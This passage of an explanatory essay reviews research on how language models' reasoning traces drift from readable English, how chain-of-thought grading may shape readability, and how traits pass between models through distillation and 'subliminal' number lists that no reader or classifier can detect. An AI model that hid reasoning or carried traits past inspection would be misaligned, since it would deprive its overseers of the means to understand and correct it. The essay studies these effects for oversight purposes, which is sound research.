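Jose found this convincing and conceded that some of the study's claims lacked good evidence. Jose still thinks an illegible passage could help a model more than no passage would, even if readable reasoning would help more. The rerun tested only R1, so it doesn't show what was happening with R1-Zero, which Jose had given an average score of 4.59.

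*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports difficulty reproducing OpenAI-style illegible reasoning in open models, and describes limits to using a language model as the judge. For example, a judge may mistake difficult text for meaningless text. In nostalgebraist's rerun, GPT-4o gave a trace one of the three worst scores partly because it contained complex chemical notation.

### Abbreviations that save no tokens

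A strange-looking trace can still be full of human habits. DeepSeek V3.2, a later model from the company that made R1, starts its traces on logic puzzles in fairly complete sentences. As it continues, it drops verbs such as "is" and "are" and the spaces after commas. Because DeepSeek penalised long traces during training, the model might seem to be developing a more compact language.

But the model's abbreviations don't make its traces shorter in tokens. In a puzzle about events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", each of which takes two tokens instead of one. It also shortened "Cat" and "Bird", which saved nothing because each abbreviation is still one token. One later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the names written out.

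These abbreviations would save effort for people writing by hand or typing, so the model probably learned them from people's notes. The occasional Chinese in its traces also suggests that it learned from human text. In one case, it wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道, meaning "also don't know". The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*. People who type Chinese usually enter the sound of a word and then choose from a list of characters, so they can easily make this mistake. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it must have learned the mistake from text that people typed, or from another model that had learned it from such text.

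The selection account would predict this, since pretraining text includes hurried notes and chat messages. A length penalty could have made the model write more like those notes, even where doing so saved no tokens.

The evidence comes from a few selected passages by one model, and it counts mainly against the idea that the model is inventing a more efficient language. People rarely invent a language to solve a problem either. They invent notation, as mathematicians did for calculus, and keep writing in their usual language around it. But languages also change without anyone inventing anything, as when a group lives on a remote island for centuries, and the abbreviations provide little evidence about whether a model's language changes this way.

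### Is drift the default?

Some researchers who have studied o3's traces closely think that word meanings drift by default if the reward depends only on the answer. Their best evidence is that meanings changed in o3 before its safety training. If they are right, developers whose models have readable traces probably did something that kept the traces readable, whether or not they meant to.

Others think readability depends much more on how a model wrote when reinforcement learning began, and on details of the training. They point out that many models, including the Chinese models Qwen, Kimi and GLM, write traces much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and may have had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero's traces were apparently much easier to follow than o3's.

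Anthropic's Claude models have unusually readable traces, but this isn't clear support for the second view, because these models don't show what would happen without pressure towards readable reasoning. Anthropic has said that it stopped deliberately rewarding the style of the traces with Claude 4.5, although the newer models still trained on traces from older ones. But Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders, the language models that read an attempt and help to set its reward, had access to the reasoning traces in some of OpenAI's recent training runs. It adds that Anthropic had accidentally graded traces too, in models including Opus 4.6. A grader that can see the reasoning may give higher scores to reasoning it can follow, even if nobody asked it to.

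The first view also risks becoming impossible to test. If its defenders count strange traces as evidence for it and attribute all readable traces to something the developer did, no trace can count against it. Defenders of the second view can also explain almost any result afterwards by calling a model's starting point good or bad.

It would help to fine-tune some copies of the same base model on tidy traces and others on rough notes, then train them all with reinforcement learning, with no grader that can see the reasoning. Until then, the reasonable conclusion is that reinforcement learning can change what some words mean, as it seems to have done in o3, but that good performance doesn't require writing as strange as o3's.

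### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller, who work on language science at Saarland University, tried to establish mathematically when drift can occur. They imagine a fixed probability distribution P_human, which gives the probability that people would write each combination of a reasoning trace z and an answer y in response to a prompt x. Nobody can calculate this distribution, but the theorems require only that it exists. The drift of a model π is then

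$$\text{drift}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

This definition uses KL, the same measure of difference as the penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy, but with the order reversed. It averages over text that people would write instead of text that the trained model writes, so it measures how improbable human writing has become for the model rather than how strange the model's writing would look to a person.

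Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets no upper limit on drift. They prove this by constructing a model that always answers correctly but first writes the trace that people would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit.

The second theorem is that drift from human language does have an upper limit under supervised fine-tuning. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, and a model that fits them at least as well as it did at the start can't be arbitrarily far from them. But the limit depends on the examples and may be high. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a model could therefore drift more in a particular fine-tuning run than in a reinforcement learning run on the same task. This matters for o3, whose repetitions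 seem to have increased during fine-tuning.

These two theorems show what reinforcement learning permits, but not what it tends to do. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as a reinforcement learning run if the expected reward never falls, even if no real algorithm would move from one model to the next. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would limit drift in practice.

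The third theorem is that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't prevent drift without giving up some performance. But the definition of drift includes the answer as well as the trace, so the theorem can hold even if a model changes only its answers. It therefore doesn't prove that the best reasoning must become unreadable.

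For example, suppose people who write out a certain calculation get the final answer wrong 1% of the time. A model writes the same reasoning as they do, with the same probabilities, but gives the wrong answer only once in a million attempts. Its drift is

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} \approx 0.08$$

A person might have written any of the model's traces, yet its drift is about 2.25 if it gives the wrong answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and infinite if it never gives the wrong answer.

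Sullivan and Koller recognise that changes in the answers alone can produce the drift, but they think it should still count as language drift. They argue that if a model kept to human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, it would have to give correct answers after mistaken reasoning, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to.

But a model can also write the correct solutions that a few people find. A model that perfectly filtered human solutions would drop every wrong one and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. Its drift would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to wrong solutions that people sometimes write, but everything it wrote would be human reasoning in human language. So the theorem doesn't show whether developers have to choose between capable models and readable ones.

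### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller also tested their suspicion that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. If it is, drift should be slight when reinforcement learning only brings out something the base model can already do.

They trained three small base models on grade-school word problems, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of written solutions, with five random seeds for each model and method, for a total of 30 runs. They then cut each trace off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess the answer from the partial trace, without the original problem. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

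The table's two legibility columns compare reinforcement learning with imitation. A negative number means the traces were less legible after reinforcement learning. "Sister runs" are the other runs of the same model with the same training method.

| Starting model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
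| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The scores before training give a model credit if either its first or its last answer was right. This matters because base models often answered a problem and then wrote more problems of their own. About two-thirds of Qwen's measured improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their traces became less legible than those of the models trained by imitation. The result was much the same when choosing copies with similar accuracy.

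This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is limited to one model that could already do the task and two that couldn't. Qwen may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to how new the task was. The imitation-trained models learned to write concise solutions in a common style, which the models guessing the answers had probably seen often. This advantage, rather than drift during reinforcement learning, may explain some of the difference in legibility.

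The sample traces from reinforcement learning are repetitive but mostly easy to read. In one, Llama refers to the $100 cost of grooming a dog as "the cost of the dog". Sullivan and Koller take this as a change in what the words refer to, but Llama is a small model that solves fewer than a quarter of the problems, so it could also just have made a mistake.

In another problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer. Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer. The numbers follow the order of the English phrase "2 fewer than 25", so the model may have started using the minus sign to mean "fewer than". One example can't show whether the model used the sign this way consistently, which would make it a private notation, or wrote the subtraction backwards by mistake.

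Whatever the words meant, they seem to have affected the model's answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the model became less likely to give its original answer. The drop occurred in every run and was usually large, so the traces did more than give the network extra time to calculate.

The Llama and Gemma runs trained with reinforcement learning were also worse at predicting one another's answers than the runs trained by imitation. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. This is plausible, since no run had to communicate with any other, but the comparison overstates the evidence for it. All the imitation runs copied the same written solutions, so we would expect them to predict one another's answers well. A comparison with several samples from the original base model would better show how far the reinforcement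 learning runs had moved apart.

If separate training runs develop their own usage, a model may have trouble following another's reasoning even when both were trained on the same problems. It would have to learn the other model's usage from its traces, as a person learns a friend's shorthand by reading enough of their notes.

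## How models pass reasoning habits to later models

Developers already train new models on traces that older ones wrote. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this happens. A company has a model attempt problems with checkable answers and keeps the answers or traces from successful attempts. It then adds them to a later model's training text, either in pretraining or just before reinforcement learning. After the later model goes through reinforcement learning too, its own successful traces can go into the next model's training text.

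R1-Zero learned first from web pages and books, then from rewards. But a model trained on earlier models' reasoning traces learns from text shaped by those models' rewards before its own reinforcement learning begins. So researchers can't assume that a habit they find in a recent base model came from people.

### What smaller models learned from R1

*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of teaching a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. DeepSeek trained one version by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other by distillation, which here means imitating R1's output.

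| Test | Reinforcement learning | Imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME, single try | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| 2024 AIME, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The imitating model learned from traces that R1, a model about twenty times as large, could produce because of its own reinforcement learning. The imitating model therefore benefited from R1's trial and error, so this result doesn't show that imitation is better than reinforcement learning in general.

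Small models seem to need a stronger model to imitate. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores hardly improved, and they began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that imitated R1 scored 55.5%. One with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

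Training on R1's traces also worked for models from another company. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.4% after imitating them. Meta had pretrained it separately, so it learned from R1 only through the text of the traces.

Imitation can pass on unwanted habits along with useful ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter copy, for example, may have got its language mixing from R1.

### Machine-written text on the web

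Even R1-Zero may have learned something from other models. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data (text that models generate for training). But some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

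Those answers probably didn't include long reasoning traces. OpenAI hid the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, from users. *RL backlog*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, calls it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek trained on them. Ordinary chatbot answers are tidier and presumably contain fewer self-corrections, so they are a poor explanation for R1-Zero's habit of writing "wait".

DeepSeek also tested Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that could not have seen a reasoning model's traces because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 18.1% of the 2025 ones. Alibaba's instruction-trained version solved 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without traces from another reasoning model, although this model may still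 have learned from ordinary chatbot answers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Newer Claude models trained on reasoning traces from older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that their training data included "synthetic data generated by other models", but its description of the data doesn't name those models or mention reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, says that some of that model's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, but it doesn't say what that data contained.

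OpenAI also says in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it uses synthetic data. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), neither model is a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. So if GPT-5.5 shares an odd habit with its predecessors, it must have got the habit from its training text or its rewards, not from their weights.

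GPT-5.5 does share one habit, frequently mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

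The habit then spread beyond that personality. As goblins became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which it reused text from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

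The examples may not fully explain the habit. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the same reward may also have taught GPT-5.5 the habit directly. Training a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples would separate the two causes, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. Mentioning goblins is also a habit of style in answers rather than a way of reasoning. Still, OpenAI's account confirms that it trains models on text from reinforcement learning, and shows how an unwanted habit can get into that text.

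### Two tokens that start a model reasoning

Machine-written traces can affect a model's reasoning before it has any reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training text. The base model solved 42% of the MATH-500 problems on a single try. The researchers then fixed the first two tokens of every answer and let the model write the rest. The first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". Accuracy rose to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by a version trained with reinforcement learning.

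Another base model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 72% to 87% when its responses started with "Alright" and a comma, which brought it to about the level of its reward-trained version. "Alright" was also the opening that helped Zhang and colleagues' smaller Qwen3 model.

For each base model, the team listed 20 candidate openings that the model was already fairly likely to write. They sampled 16 answers to each problem with each opening, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. The odd full stop is there because Olmo rarely begins an answer with "Okay" but often begins with a full stop and a blank line, after which "Okay" is the most likely token.

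Reinforcement learning also made the openings more common, raising the probability of the two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the opening, the base and reward-trained models made similar predictions when given the same text. When the opening was already fixed, further reinforcement learning added little. In these runs, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have changed how the models began.

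Opening with "Okay" did more than make Olmo's answers longer. Some other openings led Olmo to write about twice as much as it did with "Okay", but it scored lower with them than with no fixed opening.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to Olmo's midtraining text, which contains many reasoning traces written by other models, 83% of which begin with "okay." To test whether this caused the effect, the team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining text and repeated that stage of training.

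With the original text, a model that had to start with "Chicken" solved 2.4% of the problems, and in one case made up a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited text, it solved 37.2%, almost the same as the 38.3% it solved when starting with "Okay". Elsewhere, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food. Both scores are far below 78% because the team used only a tenth as much midtraining text as Olmo's developers had.

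In a similar edit, the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. Asking the model to "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as asking it to "Think step by step". The phrase that helped GPT-3 and Buckner's logic students may therefore help some models because of what usually follows it in their training text, regardless of what the words mean.

Beginning an answer with "Okay" still improved Olmo's accuracy after the team removed the word from the midtraining text. It had also improved accuracy before midtraining, so Olmo must have learned part of the association from earlier text, and it is harder to tell whether people or models wrote that text. But the habit of checking is closely tied to the machine-written traces. When Olmo began with "Okay", 97% of its answers contained phrases such as "let me double-check", compared with 5% when it began with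 "To", as in "To solve this". Beginning with "Okay" also made its internal activity more like its activity on those traces, while beginning with "To" made it write more like a textbook.

The finding that base models can already reason therefore doesn't show that they learned to do so only from human writing. The selection account may still be right that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits the base model has, even if the base model learned some of them from other models. The models that wrote the traces may have learned those habits from people or developed them through reinforcement learning, and we can't tell which from Olmo's training text.

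The result may not apply to every model. The team found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they warn that the effect may be unusually strong in models trained on many traces that begin the same way. They also studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, while most commercial models go through several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

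A person reading Olmo's training text could notice that the traces start with "Okay" and contain a lot of checking. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also pass on a trait through text in which no reader would find it. They called this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment.

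Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that was not a properly formatted list and used 10,000 of the rest to train a student, which was a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's, and did so more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

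The effect was sometimes very large. When the team used politicians instead of animals, one Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. But a simple classifier trained on the numbers could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

The effect also varied a lot. It was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

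A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it to produce the teacher's numbers can also change its answers about animals. If student and teacher started with the same weights, these side effects tend to make the student more like the teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of this that Cloud and colleagues proved: from a shared starting point, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss.

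This is different from copying a readable habit. Llama could learn from R1 because the traces showed how to work through a problem, and a person who read enough of them could learn the same methods. Reading the numbers from the teacher model that preferred owls wouldn't make a person like owls, and in Cloud and colleagues' experiments most models with a different base didn't pick up the preference either. Developers can also search traces for a readable habit and remove the examples, as OpenAI did with the goblin habit, but the numbers contain nothing comparable to search for.

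Vo and colleagues followed one such trait through ten generations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model until it mentioned owls in every answer about animals, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated. They trained another fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and so on. Across three such chains, owls appeared in 55.6% of the first generation's answers and 21.1% of the tenth's. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

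The team had chosen two of the three teachers because they produced many usable lists, so these chains were favourable cases. Another teacher wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, so the filter removed nearly all its output. Its student had little to learn from, and the trait disappeared.

Subliminal learning may also matter less in practice than these experiments suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of the small added set that LoRA uses. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when given the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in its training, but only 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service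 works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

In Vo and colleagues' chains, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls when the system prompt was removed. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. A developer who tests only what a model writes could miss an inherited trait that appears under other instructions.

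Developers may be able to pass on the useful effects of reasoning traces while blocking some of the unwanted ones. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied most strongly early in training. In one experiment, students trained with the penalty on French reasoning traces kept answering English questions in English and still gained much of the improvement on grade-school mathematics.

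### How far this resembles cultural evolution

In cultural evolution, one learner finds a useful method, others copy it, and some methods spread further than others. All three happened with R1. Reinforcement learning on a very large model produced long traces that reached right answers, DeepSeek selected good ones, and six smaller models, which DeepSeek also released, learned to imitate them. This fits Heyes's account, in which successful ways of thinking spread because their holders have more students.

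Copying can also make further discoveries possible. Gandhi and colleagues found that a Llama model gained much more from reinforcement learning after it had copied habits such as checking its work. Similarly, a pupil who learns algebra at school can start from methods that took mathematicians centuries to find.

Useless habits can spread by copying too. If GPT-5.5 picked up its goblin habit from an earlier model's text, the habit had become a meme, like the drumming in Dennett's story once others joined in.

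Engineers decide which traces a later model learns from, so the process is more like breeding than the spread of slang or a tune through a town. But the difference is limited, because schools also choose what children learn, and breeders don't foresee everything they select. OpenAI chose both the reward and the fine-tuning examples but got goblins it hadn't intended, much as suppliers who bred mice to mature quickly also got short-lived ones.

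A bigger difference is that human pupils have different brains and histories, so a method that spreads widely among them has to suit many kinds of learner. In Vo and colleagues' chains, every student began as an identical copy of the same model, so quirks could survive even if no other kind of learner could pick them up. R1's traces improved Llama, which had learned from different text, so that case is closer to human teaching.

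A model can pass on a reasoning habit that no person understands, because supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the whole example, including an opening "Okay" and any detour in the middle. If developers select traces only for correct answers, the student can learn from traces that no person can follow. DeepSeek did begin R1's training with readable examples and reward the use of one language, so human readers still had some influence on what R1's students copied.

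Unlike real training, Vo and colleagues' experiment also had no rewards to reinforce what was copied, so the preference for owls faded from one generation to the next. When developers apply a new round of reinforcement learning to each model, it again strengthens copied habits that help the model reach right answers, and it may also strengthen useless habits that often appear in the same attempts.
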